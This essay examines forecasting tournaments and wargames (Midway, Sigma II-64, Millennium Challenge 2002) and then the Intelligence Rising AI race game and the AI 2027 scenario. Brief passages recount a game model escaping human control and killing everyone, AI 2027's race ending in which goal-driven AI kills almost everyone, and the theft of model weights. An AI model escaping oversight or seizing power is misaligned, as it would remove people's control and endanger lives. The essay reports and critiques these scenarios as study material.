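Tetlock later helped to run the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that the team randomly assigned volunteers to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to generate new futures, use decision trees, and avoid predicting too much change or giving probabilities that total more than 1. Probability training taught them to start from a reference class (how often similar events have happened), average several estimates, and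 watch for overconfidence.

In the first year (September 2011 to April 2012), people with scenario training forecast better than people with no training, and people with probability training did better still. The team scored forecasts with the original Brier score, which runs from 0 to 2, with lower scores being better. On yes-or-no questions, it is twice as high as the common form. The table gives average scores on questions that stayed open for at least a month.

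| | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, no training | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Individuals, scenario training | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Individuals, probability training | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Teams, no training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Teams, scenario training | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Teams, probability training | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Scenario training helped most in the first week, when forecasters knew least about a question. By the last week, teams with scenario training did slightly worse than teams with none. The differences are small, and the paper doesn't test this pattern. Still, it makes sense that imagining more possibilities helps most before the news has ruled any out.

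The result doesn't contradict Tetlock's earlier finding, because the course included a warning about the error he had found. It suggests that scenario work improves forecasts when forecasters also learn to keep their probabilities consistent. The project kept only the probability training for the second year. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning improved accuracy by 6 to 11 percent across four years of tournaments.

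Reference classes can mislead too. One question asked whether government forces would be involved in a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at roughly 20 percent, the historical rate, and lowered their estimates as months passed without one. On December 11, a Chinese fisherman fatally stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. The problem is greater with advanced AI, because there is no historical rate for how governments respond to the theft of a model that can do AI research.

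### The Japanese games before Midway

Unlike the experiments on scenarios, a wargame has an umpire who can change what happens. The usual cautionary example is the Japanese navy's game of its planned attack on Midway, which Admiral Yamamoto hosted aboard the battleship *Yamato* on May 1–4, 1942. His chief of staff, Rear Admiral Ugaki, ran the game as chief umpire.

*You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021), by the curator Rob Doane for the Naval War College Museum, describes a Japanese wargame of the planned attack on Midway. The player commanding the American side sent bombers from Midway's airfield against the Japanese carriers. An umpire rolled dice and scored nine hits, enough to sink *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Admiral Ugaki, who was running the game, reduced the hits to three, which kept *Akagi* afloat. *Kaga* sank, but reappeared in a later game about New Caledonia and Fiji. A month later, in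 the actual battle, American aircraft sank both ships and two other carriers.

The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battle of Midway* gives a stronger version of the story, in which the officer playing the Americans did exactly what Admiral Nimitz later did and the umpire ruled it impossible. But in the incident Doane describes, the attack came from land-based bombers. In the real battle, land-based bombers dropped dozens of bombs on the carriers and hit nothing, while dive bombers from American carriers did the damage. Ugaki was therefore right that nine hits was a freak result. The ships hit in the game were also hit in the battle, but a navy that took the game's result literally would have prepared for the wrong aircraft.

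The evidence for the story is also thin. No records of the game survive, and the only witness to describe Ugaki's ruling was Fuchida Mitsuo, who commanded *Akagi*'s air group and co-wrote a book about the battle in 1951. Parshall (2010), in *Reflecting on Fuchida, or "A Tale of Three Whoppers"*, attacked his reliability. Bennett (2013), in *Research & Debate*, called that attack unsound, and Polmar (2017), in *Commentary*, sided with Bennett. A key point in their dispute is whether Fuchida demanded a third strike on Pearl Harbor, which affects his general credibility but doesn't settle what Ugaki did.

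By Fuchida's account, somebody asked during the Japanese wargame what the carriers would do if enemy carriers appeared on their flank while they were attacking Midway. Naval Wargames' *More Midway and the Fixed Wargame Hypothesis* (2011) credits the game with an order to Admiral Nagumo, who commanded the carriers, to keep half his torpedo bombers armed for use against ships. The precaution failed on the day of the battle, when Nagumo began rearming his reserve aircraft for a second strike on the island.

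A comment on the same blog cites the historian Alan Zimm's argument that even the return of *Kaga* was defensible, because the later game was about a different operation and would have been pointless without the ships that operation required.

Fuchida's more serious charge was that every operation, from Midway and the Aleutians to the assault on Hawaii, succeeded in the games without the slightest difficulty, partly because Ugaki kept overruling the umpires. If he was right, the rulings together would have given the commanders four days' experience of a plan that could not fail, even if each ruling may have been defensible on its own. CIMSEC's *Interwar-Period Gaming Today for Conflicts Tomorrow* describes this as a wider habit among Japanese officers of the period, who came to treat what happened in games as evidence.

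### A warning about Vietnam

A 1964 Pentagon wargame left policy unchanged even though nobody altered its result. The game was part of a study testing whether bombing North Vietnam would persuade its government to give up the war in the South. *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (Kempster, 1985) draws on an account by Robert H. Johnson, the State Department official who led the study. The team playing North Vietnam, led by General Earle Wheeler, responded to the bombing by sending more troops south. The game ended with the Americans still bombing and South Vietnam in a worse state than ever.

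The United States began sustained bombing a few months later, and the North did send more troops. Kempster doesn't name the game, but writers usually identify it as Sigma II-64, which the Joint War Games Agency's *Sigma II-64 final report* places in September 1964. His date of late summer fits, but he calls Wheeler the Army's chief of staff, a post Wheeler had left in July. Some details may therefore come from the earlier game described in the agency's *Sigma I-64 Final Report*, which officials played on April 6–9.

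Johnson had assurances that officials at the highest levels read his report. He thought they went ahead anyway because they saw no alternative, since a negotiated settlement would probably have led to an early Communist takeover. The game showed how the plan could fail, but his committee had no better strategy to offer them.

The committee had also doubted the bombing theory before anyone played. The game strengthened its doubts, just as a game run by believers might have strengthened their belief. Wheeler's team was right about the North's response, but one accurate game does not show that such games are usually accurate. People retell this one because it came true, and they have mostly forgotten the games that predicted disasters that never happened.

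### The fleet in Millennium Challenge 2002

In July 2002 a retired Marine general, Paul Van Riper, commanded the enemy in Millennium Challenge, an American military exercise that combined live troops with computer simulation. The exercise cost $250 million and involved more than 13,500 people. The enemy was a Gulf country, which the U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (2002) identifies as Iran, though with a regime that behaved more like Iraq's.

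Jones's *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes* describes how Van Riper sent orders by courier and signalled to aircraft with lanterns, so the Americans had no radio traffic to intercept. He then struck first, with missiles from commercial ships and radio-silent aircraft. Nineteen American ships, including the carrier, sank within ten minutes. The organisers refloated most of them and restricted his tactics, and the American side won.

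Van Riper's own report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), partly declassified in 2024, gives a more exact account than most retellings, in which the whole fleet is restored. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience assessed the damage from the simulated missile hits. The exercise's control group then ruled that only four ships had sunk, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper wrote that the group chose this number so that the American side could continue.

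The naval officer later learned that a fault in the simulation had prevented American missiles from shooting down missiles launched from the air. When he removed every hit by an air-launched missile, only one more ship survived, the cruiser *Antietam*, so that particular fault didn't explain the defeat.

Faults in the simulation might explain Van Riper's success against the fleet. Naval Gazing's *Millennium Challenge 2002* (2018) relays an account from generals involved in the exercise. According to the generals, somebody switched off the simulated ship defences because they kept firing at airliners. The simulation also moved the ships to match the positions of the real ones, which had to stay in a small box close to shore. If so, Van Riper fired at a fleet that was too near and couldn't defend itself. The official report mentions neither fault, and Naval Gazing acknowledges that it can't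 tell which of the rival accounts is right.

The organisers had a good reason to restore the ships. About a fifth of the forces were training with live fire at American bases, and the wargaming expert Micah Zenko told Jones that they could not have done so realistically without the carrier group. General Kernan, who oversaw the exercise, said at a Pentagon briefing that September that it was an experiment and that the enemy was free to think but "not unconstrained" (*Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, 2002). He had earlier told the public that the exercise was "free play" and that Van Riper had a chance to win.

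The events after the restart matter more than the refloating. According to Van Riper's report, the exercise director began bypassing him on July 29 and sending instructions directly to his staff. One message to the simulation operators specified which of his missile launchers were already destroyed and which had their radars switched on. Only the Americans could start a fight at night. Van Riper wrote that from July 29 the Americans no longer faced a "thinking and adaptive enemy". The fighting in the last two weeks therefore can't show whether the new American methods would have beaten such an enemy.

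The exercise also gave the Americans weapons that did not yet exist. It was set in 2007, and the American side fired 67 more missile interceptors than it could have had by then, even if the first 50 had arrived a year early. Van Riper warned against drawing any conclusion from the apparent success of the missile defences, though he rated several other flaws as minor.

The *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* nevertheless calls the exercise "the most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date". At the briefing, Kernan was more careful about the concepts, saying that only two of the four main ones were ready to go forward. He held back the two for predicting an enemy's reactions and analysing the enemy as a system.

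Van Riper's victory has the same limits as the later American one. It came in an exercise that began with the American ships already inside the Gulf. It revealed a kind of attack the navy needed to study, but the navy could not learn from one run of a faulty simulation how often such an attack would succeed.

### What thirty runs can show

Repeating a game reduces the effect of luck. Suppose a sponsor runs the theft game 30 times and the two governments never go to war. If war had a chance p in each run, and the runs were independent, the chance of seeing no war in 30 runs would be

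(1 − p)³⁰

With p at 10 percent this is about 4 percent, so a true rate of 10 percent or more would make the result surprising. The usual statistical limit is the rate that would produce no wars only 5 percent of the time:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives an approximate upper limit on the rate of an outcome that never occurred. Thirty runs without a war therefore suggest that the rate of war in that game is below about 10 percent, but not that it is zero. If war broke out in one run in twenty on average, a set of 30 runs would include no wars about 21 percent of the time.

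The runs must also be independent, and they seldom are. Suppose three facilitators led ten runs each, and each had a fixed opinion about whether a theft could lead to war. The sponsor would then have three independent observations instead of 30, and the limit would rise from about 10 percent to 63 percent.

Playing a wargame more times gives a more precise estimate of how often an outcome occurs in the game, but not of how often it would occur in the world. If Ugaki had played Midway 30 times and removed the worst hits each time, Japan would have kept most of its carriers in all 30 games. The calculation would have put the chance of disaster below 10 percent, and a computer that played the same game 3,000 times would have lowered that limit to 0.1 percent. Both limits would have been correct for Ugaki's game, but neither would have measured the risk to the real carriers.

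Counts are more useful for comparing two versions of one game. Suppose the American team imposes sanctions in 20 of 30 runs when it knows who stole the model, and in 8 of 30 when it doesn't. The difference is 40 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 23 points. Luck alone is unlikely to explain this, so the sponsor has learned that certainty about the culprit matters to these players under these rules. The sponsor would need other evidence to judge whether it would matter as much to a real president.

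### How designers can limit the damage

Defenders of wargames reply that these are failures of particular games, and that good practice prevents most of them. A careful debrief can show players which results came from their decisions and which came from the umpire. At the end of Millennium Challenge, Van Riper read the private notes of the ambassador who had played his country's supreme leader, and learned that the ambassador had been hiding his real aims from him, which he could otherwise only have suspected. But a debrief depends on what people are willing to admit, and few officers on the *Yamato* would have told Ugaki that his rulings had made the plan look safer than it was.

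Published rules allow outsiders to check a game without relying on anyone's memory. Researchers at the Hoover Institution have digitised rule books from the US Naval War College's games between the world wars, including the charts that set the effects of torpedoes. A historian can compare the charts with how torpedoes performed in the Second World War, but no one can do this for the Midway game. Published rules help less when the facilitator decides most outcomes by judgement, as in many AI games, unless the facilitator writes down the reason for each ruling.

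A sponsor could test how much a game's result depends on the umpire by giving the same moves to two facilitators who disagree about AI. Millennium Challenge included such a test by accident, when the naval officer and the control group ruled on the same attack and reached very different numbers. If both facilitators rule that the stolen model gives China a decisive lead, the result doesn't depend on which of them ran the game. It may still depend on a belief they share, so it helps to choose at least one from outside the circle of people who usually run such games.

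Designers can also vary the starting conditions to test how much an outcome depends on them. If Van Riper had attacked once with the fleet in the Gulf and again with it far out at sea, the navy would have learned how much his success depended on the ships' position. In the theft game, the designers could change how far ahead the American company is, or how quickly stolen weights become useful. An outcome that recurs despite all these changes deserves more attention than one that requires a particular start, though the designers still choose which changes to try.

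None of these measures shows whether the players leave more confident than they should be. A sponsor could find out by borrowing the Istanbul design and randomly choosing half the players to estimate the probability of sanctions before the game, and the other half to estimate it afterwards. The difference between the groups would show how far the game had moved the players' estimates. To learn whether the game made them more accurate, the sponsor would need to ask enough questions whose answers will soon be known, such as whether a government will publish a promised rule by June, to compare the two groups' Brier scores.

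## Intelligence Rising: 43 games of an AI race

Designers seldom run an AI wargame often enough to look for patterns in its outcomes, but three facilitators ran Intelligence Rising 43 times between September 2020 and July 2024. Its players represent governments and technology companies racing to build "radically transformative AI", meaning AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who include all three facilitators, report that these races usually made the game's world less stable and that agreements to slow down seldom held. Some of these results came from the players' choices, but the rules made others very likely.

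### The rules

The four teams in the standard game are the US government, the Chinese government, Google's parent company Alphabet, and the Chinese technology company Tencent. Microsoft or Baidu sometimes replaces one of the companies. A session takes about four hours and each turn represents two years, according to *Intelligence Rising*, a description of the game by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge.

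Every team has scores for hard power (mainly military), soft power, cyber power and budget, and draws on them to take two policy actions per turn. At least one must be public, according to *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the slides that introduce players to the game. Each team also has units of "AI talent", which stand for researchers, data and computing power. It must assign all of these units to research every turn, but it can keep the assignment secret.

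A technology tree shows which advances a team needs before it can start on the next. In the online version, which the designers began testing in 2020, the tree has one branch for AI that works with language and models the world, and another for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. New technologies unlock products and capabilities that strengthen a team, such as automated propaganda, which adds a point of soft power. New technologies also create "concerns", such as misinformation, which lower global stability if nobody deals with them. The fourth and highest level leads to two kinds of transformative AI. One is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in this game means a single system that acts to achieve goals. The other is comprehensive AI services, in which many specialised systems share the work.

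A team wins if it develops either kind safely, or if one of its scores stays three points above the next highest for a full turn. Everybody loses if global stability reaches zero or if someone develops transformative AI without enough safety measures.

The facilitator rolls six-sided dice to settle what teams attempt, and a five or a six is a success. In an early version, a research project got one die for each unit of talent. If one success is enough, a project with n dice succeeds with probability

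1 − (2/3)ⁿ

which is 33 percent with one die, 70 percent with three and 91 percent with six.

Players can propose any policy action, so the facilitator has to judge what most proposals would lead to. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the three facilitators ruled somewhat differently on matters such as the nationalisation of a company and the safety of an advanced AI system. The ruling on safety can decide whether humanity survives the game.

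### An example turn

Suppose a game has reached 2028. Alphabet has six units of talent and leads on the technology tree, with Tencent a level behind. The Chinese government's cyber power is 6, and no other team's is above 4. Global stability started at 7 out of 10 and has dropped to 3.

The turn begins with negotiation. The US team asks Alphabet to slow down, and Alphabet promises to put safety first if the government leaves it alone. Alphabet then secretly assigns four units of talent to the next level of the tree and only two to safety research. It uses its policy actions to publicize its safety record and to offer Tencent's researchers high salaries. The US team gives visas to foreign AI researchers and, with an election coming, uses its other action to make the president more popular. The Chinese team publicly proposes a safety treaty and secretly sets out to steal Alphabet's research,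 while Tencent puts all its talent into catching up.

With four dice, Alphabet has an 80 percent chance of at least one success, and it reaches the next level. The facilitator judges how well Alphabet's defences would hold up, rolls for the theft, and privately tells the Chinese team that it worked. Everyone hears that stability has fallen to 2, but the Americans don't know that Tencent can start the next turn at the same level as Alphabet. If China also raises its cyber power to 7 and nobody narrows the gap for a full turn, it wins without building transformative AI.

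The Chinese players chose to steal the research. But the designers had given them a secret action, a stock of cyber power, and a way to win by having much more of it than anyone else.

### From free play to fixed rules

The game grew out of a role-play in July 2017 between Shahar Avin of CSER in Cambridge and two researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page. CSER notes that the role-play "did not end well". Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, traces the project to his survey of methods for studying the future, which had identified high-quality role-play as important.

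For the next two years the game had hardly any rules. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes more than 30 events with between 3 and 70 participants, who chose their own roles and could attempt anything. The designers asked them to be realistic but not too cautious, so that about one in ten of their actions would be something they thought had only a 10 percent chance of happening. In one game, three players played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. By 2035 their world had 17.1 percent unemployment, a mostly contented public living partly on a universal basic income, several reports that someone had built AGI, and a Chinese plan for a small city on Mars.

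Games this varied were hard to compare. In September 2019 the designers held a five-day workshop in Oxford and produced a version with fixed teams, limited talent and a technology tree. The early structured games had eight roles, such as the US secretary of defense and the head of Tencent's AI lab. Avin and colleagues soon noticed patterns that had not been clear in the free games. In almost all the structured games, players kept putting everything they could spare into more advanced AI, even after earlier advances had proved destabilising.

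The game's structure made patterns easier to see, but it may also have created some of them. For instance, the later slides require teams to assign all their talent every turn. A team can put its talent into safety research but can't leave it unused, so the rules force some of the constant research.

### Who played and who kept the record

Five of the 43 games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has many members who work on AI risk. These games had 20 to 60 players each. The other 38 were for existing groups, usually of 8 to 12 people. These groups included seven university courses, seven think tanks or charities, six student groups, four AI companies and two insurance companies. Clients paid for 22 of the 43 games.

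The players knew more about AI than most people do. In at least ten games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15 more than half were training to. They were mostly young, well educated and affluent, and from Europe or North America. Twenty-one games took place in Britain, seven in the United States, one in Singapore and none in China, though eight were fully remote.

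After each game, the facilitator was supposed to fill in a form covering the main events and ranking eleven themes by how strongly they had featured. Only 17 games have a completed form. Facilitators also wrote reports to clients for about a quarter of the games, and these games may overlap with the 17. For many of the rest, the study relies on what one or two people remembered, in some cases nearly four years later.

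Alexander Saeri, the one author who had not run any of the games, organised the recollections. He gave each facilitator the forms from their own games, and each separately listed insights, recurring events and changes of mind. The three then met, put their answers on virtual sticky notes and grouped them. Writing the lists separately prevented the first person to speak from setting the agenda, but the lists were still not independent, because the facilitators had designed the game together and regularly compared notes on how to run it.

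The paper groups recurring events into 12 clusters and mostly describes their frequency with phrases such as "often" or "in quite a few games". Without counts, a reader can't tell whether "often" means 15 games or 35, or whether the facilitators remember the dramatic games better than the dull ones.

### What kept happening

In some games two companies raced each other, in others governments raced through companies they supported, and in a large minority the governments competed directly. Company players told governments that safety was important, then neglected it until the last turns or tried to get someone else to pay for it. The bloc in second place sometimes attacked a rival that was about to build transformative AI.

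Theft was among the most common events. Late in the game, one side often led in cyber power and the other in research, and a theft during the final turn could suddenly make them equal. Many players realized only then that they had failed to protect what they had spent hours developing.

The teams usually divided by country. The Chinese government and its company often sat together and planned as one team, though the facilitators had introduced them as separate teams and had not told them to cooperate. American companies also sided with their government, but deceived it more often. In around a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan to take control of its chip factories. This slowed American companies but did not stop them.

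Teams agreed to slow down or to build transformative AI jointly in only a few games, and at least one party usually broke the agreement. Agreements drafted in the last turns were hasty and often collapsed into cyber or military conflict. Teams did best when they started building trust early and agreed on ways to check one another's compliance.

In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy transformative AI the chance to wait because of safety concerns. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that no team took it. Many of these players were already worried about AI risk. Some groups paused development earlier, which often led to a better ending, though the facilitators consider such pauses less realistic.

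### Players or rules?

Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the relevant game mechanics beside most of the patterns they report, which helps readers separate what the players decided from what the designers built into the game.

| Pattern | Supplied by the rules or the facilitator | Decided by the players |
|---|---|---|
| Teams steal research | Cyber power, secret actions and a win for a large cyber lead | To use their few actions on theft |
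| Governments react too late | Companies run ahead and create concerns unless governments act first | Not to act first |
| US elections disrupt cooperation | An election every two turns, which dice help to decide | How the new president behaves |
| National blocs form | Two governments, with a company from each country | To plan together without instructions |
| China nationalises companies more easily | Extra checks when the US team tries it | To attempt it at all |
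| Agreements fail | The facilitator may secretly invite each party to defect | To accept the invitation |
| Nobody delays deployment | A team that deploys safely wins | To refuse the delay on offer |

The claim about nationalisation has the weakest support. The facilitator makes an American takeover pass extra tests, which represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge by the company. These may be sensible assumptions about American politics, but they make a takeover harder in the game by design, so the game's results are not evidence that it would be harder in reality.

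The danger of several teams finishing together also comes from a rule. Each team that builds transformative AI on the last turn makes a separate roll for safety, and a single failure causes a bad ending. If each roll has a 70 percent chance of success, the chance that all succeed is 49 percent for two teams and 34 percent for three. Real risks may combine in the same way, but two companies that had shared their safety research would probably succeed or fail together more often than independent rolls would.

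We can learn more from the alliance between China and Tencent, because the players came up with it and nothing in the rules required it. But most of the players were Westerners, so it shows how they imagine the Chinese state and its companies. The facilitators observed that players were more comfortable in Western roles and that confidence did not guarantee an accurate portrayal. Green's role-players could draw on their own experience of work and argument to play a nurse or a manager, but few Intelligence Rising players could have known what a technology executive tells a Chinese minister in private.

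The refusal to delay is the best candidate for a real discovery, since players who cared about safety rejected an option that the facilitator offered them. It suggests that being in a race can change what concerned people are willing to do, much as players on the Panalba boards made a choice that hardly anyone made when answering as themselves. But the players also had reasons to go ahead that came from the format of the game. A player gains nothing by waiting on the last turn, whereas a real company that waits six months still exists afterwards. After four hours, people also want to know how the story ends.

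The designers could test how much of a pattern comes from a rule by changing only that rule. For example, they could let all four teams win together if they deploy safely, or continue the game for two more turns after a team chooses to wait. If teams still refused to delay, the rules would be a less likely explanation. The 43 games can't provide this test because their core rules stayed the same.

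The designers made a major change in 2023, when they added a "policy tree" based on newer research into governing advanced AI. The facilitators had noticed that government players struggled to think of useful regulations. If governments still acted too late with policies ready to choose from, a lack of ideas would not explain the delay. Gruetzemacher and colleagues excluded games with the policy tree from their study, which kept the 43 games comparable but left out evidence on this question.

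### What the facilitators came to believe

Running the game made the facilitators much more worried about war. They now think a state that is losing the race may attack before its rival can deploy transformative AI, because it expects to lose its independence otherwise. The mechanism is plausible, and officials could examine it without accepting anything else about the game. But the rules exaggerate it. A losing team has little to protect on the last turn because the game is about to end, while a real government would have to consider nuclear retaliation against its people.

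They also grew more accepting of a Chinese victory, provided that Western states kept their autonomy and values. They had seen strong safety efforts fail because the trailing side started a conflict to avoid living under its rival's system. They therefore concluded that guaranteeing autonomy, for democracies and non-democracies alike, is critical if one AI system is going to dominate. They could not say how anyone would enforce this guarantee after one side had won.

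Part of this change comes from how players portrayed China. Teams playing China tended to put more effort into safety than those playing AI companies, and were often more predictable than those playing the American government. Policymakers should be cautious about this finding because Europeans and Americans usually played the Chinese leadership.

Some of the other changes in the facilitators' views depend less on the game for support. They became more doubtful that information and lobbying can change what companies do while the companies' incentives stay the same. They also concluded that states need their own technical staff, because AI research has become more secretive and companies have powerful lobbies. Their mood shifted between pessimism and optimism, and they disagree about how hopeful to be.

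### The authors' defence

Gruetzemacher and colleagues disclose most of the weaknesses a critic would look for. The three facilitators are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and they found new colleagues through their professional networks. They admit to "both explicitly and implicitly pushing narratives in particular directions". Their funding came first from the Long-Term Future Fund, part of the effective altruism movement, and then from a private donor. The designers, funders and many players thus came from overlapping circles, and could have shared a mistaken assumption that nobody present was likely to challenge.

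Besides the game's use in teaching, the paper defends its realism, on the grounds that at least 39 of the 43 games had some players who worked in AI or were training to. Expertise helps with questions such as how a company might hide a research project, but it helps less in judging whether a race is inevitable if the experts learned to think about AI in the same community.

Another objection is that four teams leave out nearly everyone. The authors answer that very few companies and states can steer advanced AI, and that other actors rarely affected the result in the early free games. But in those games the facilitator decided what the other actors could achieve. The authors also concede that the game did not reflect the importance of start-ups, which appeared only as outside shocks while real ones were building some of the best AI products.

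Their best defence is that the game's rapid AI progress turned out to be closer to reality than their own slower median estimates, as they found to their "chagrin" by 2024. In 2019 Avin and colleagues had called this pace a limitation. They had chosen it partly for drama and partly because decision-makers would most need preparation if AI did advance quickly, and they told players about this bias in every debrief. The finding counts in favour of the lower levels of the technology tree, but it doesn't show that the facilitators were right about what states would do at the top level, which nobody had reached.

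The facilitator's judgement remains the hardest problem to fix. In a discussion of *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, someone who had tried two other AI games also noticed it. They wished for accurate responses to players' creative strategies, but felt that the game master had time only for "quick ad-hoc calls".

### A game reported as evidence

On March 3, 2025, Axios wrote in *Seeing the future of AI* that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition and the reckless adoption of unsafe technology. The article drew on the study's preprint (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) and repeated its finding that companies stress safety to governments but often neglect it internally.

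"Validates" is the wrong word, because the game could validate the alarm only if it had a fair chance of producing a different result. Its developers were already concerned about an AI race, so they built a game about one, and many of the players shared their concern. Axios attributed the findings to the developers but didn't explain that they were reporting their own recollections of games they had run.

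In the same article, Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the facilitators, said that the course of a race depends heavily on who governs in Washington, and that real events were confirming this. In the games, a switch from a Democratic to a Republican president usually upset earlier agreements. But the rules set when elections happen, and the players decide what a Republican president is like. The facilitators had found that even American players were bad at switching from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other. The games therefore give little reason to expect one party to be more disruptive than the other, though they do show planners that an AI agreement may have to survive an election.

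The game's makers are open about wanting to persuade people. CSER lists making transformative AI and its risks "feel more plausible" to policy staff and students as one of its aims. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, published in August 2025, describes a session in Paris for 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The US team blocked chip exports to China within the first hour, and the facilitator announced that this made an invasion of Taiwan more likely. When nobody invested in safety that turn, he warned that disaster was only a matter of time unless the teams found a way to collaborate. In the game's 2027, one team deployed a model without being sure it was safe, and the model escaped human control and killed everyone with new nanotechnology.

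The players chose to race and to deploy. Under the game's rules, the facilitator narrates what follows, and a facilitator with other beliefs might have ruled that the model failed in a damaging but survivable way. TIME was more careful than Axios and pointed out that the creators' view of AI is "baked into the game's rules". Gruetzemacher, who ran the session, told the magazine he hoped players would leave with "a more visceral sense" of how fast things can go wrong.

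### What players take away

The facilitators believe the game can change minds considerably. They saw players become more open to the idea of transformative AI, more aware of cybersecurity and computing power, and humbler about plans that depend on other people's cooperation. Players often dealt with privacy and misinformation in early turns and with catastrophe in later ones. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call these observations impressions, which is fair because players who have just enjoyed a four-hour game may say what they think the facilitator wants to hear.

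Better evidence should exist, because CSER describes surveying players before and after the game and observing them during play, and promises publications "shortly". A preprint by Gruetzemacher and colleagues cites a forthcoming evaluation by Lara Mani and colleagues, but it doesn't seem to have been published. Mani helped design the online game, so the evaluation would not be fully independent. If it found that players had become more alarmed, that would show that the makers had achieved one of their aims, but not that the players' new beliefs were more accurate.

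The game has also reached a wider audience. Labocine's listing for *Intelligence Rising* (2026) describes a 75-minute British documentary in which the historian Yuval Harari and leaders from the EU, China and the United States take part in an AI wargame. If somebody recorded the Chinese participants' reasoning as well as their performance, they could correct some of the guesses Western players make about Beijing.

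Gruetzemacher and colleagues would like other teams to build their own games about AI and compare the results. A player who had enjoyed Intelligence Rising with several effective altruism groups made one early variant, *AGI development role playing game*. It gives each team its own goals, resources and weaknesses, and adds a team for the "AI Alignment Community". A comparison would be more informative if people who doubt that there will be a race built the second game, and if they wrote down how they would rule on the theft of a model before a theft came up in play.

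## AI 2027: a dated essay whose forecast moved

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario essay whose five authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, extended existing trends, and took comments from more than 100 people. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the AI Futures Project, which published the essay in April 2025. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting initiative. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the team's text to make it livelier.

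The AI 2027 team wrote the story in chronological order. They described the period up to mid-2025, asked what would happen next, described that, and continued until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started again. After finishing a grim ending, they wrote a more hopeful branch from roughly the same premises.

Unlike most scenario planners, these authors aimed for "predictive accuracy". In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explained that they wrote what they thought most likely on large questions, such as how far governments would get involved, but then had to add details they knew were improbable. He recalled giving perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance to the particular goals the AI systems adopt in the story.

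Kokotajlo had published an earlier, shorter scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021. It anticipated AI that reasons step by step, American controls on chip exports, and training runs costing $100 million. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander calls it a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. Alexander is Kokotajlo's co-author, so he is not a neutral judge, and one good scenario can't show that the method is reliable, but most essayists have less of a forecasting record.

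### The story

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that builds AI mainly to speed up its own AI research. By early 2026 its algorithms are improving 50 percent faster than they would without AI. In mid-2026 the Chinese government takes control of the country's AI research and starts concentrating its chips at one enormous site beside a nuclear power plant. By late 2026 the job market for junior programmers is in turmoil, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington.

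In AI 2027, China steals the weights of OpenBrain's best model, Agent-2, in February 2027. The thieves use an insider's credentials to copy the weights in pieces from about 25 servers in under two hours. The US president retaliates with cyberattacks, which do little damage because China has already cut the targeted site off from outside networks. The same five authors chose both the attack and the response.

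A month later OpenBrain has Agent-3, which codes better than any human. The company runs 200,000 copies of it, but its algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, because coding is just one part of research. By the end of the year AI is better than people at everything. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps developing AI that has its own goals, and the AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the company goes back to AI whose reasoning people can follow, and a few humans keep control.

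AI 2027 mostly extends trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores up to the end of 2026. After that, AI in the story begins to speed up its own development, and the authors were less confident in their forecast. They thought the progress described for 2027 could plausibly go up to five times slower or faster.

### The most likely year and the median

The year in the title was the authors' mode, the year in which they thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was most likely to arrive. By AGI they mean, roughly, AI that can match or beat the best human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work. Their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving, were later.

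The most likely year for AGI and the median year can be years apart. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028 and 10 percent in 2029, and spreads the remaining 45 percent over later years and the possibility that it never arrives. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative probability first passes 50 percent. The forecaster also thinks there is an 80 percent chance that AGI will not arrive in 2027.

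When the essay came out, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. The essay also used an earlier milestone, the superhuman coder, which is an AI that can do any coding task as well as a leading company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. Two versions of the project's statistical model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for this milestone. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he suspected the model had left something out.

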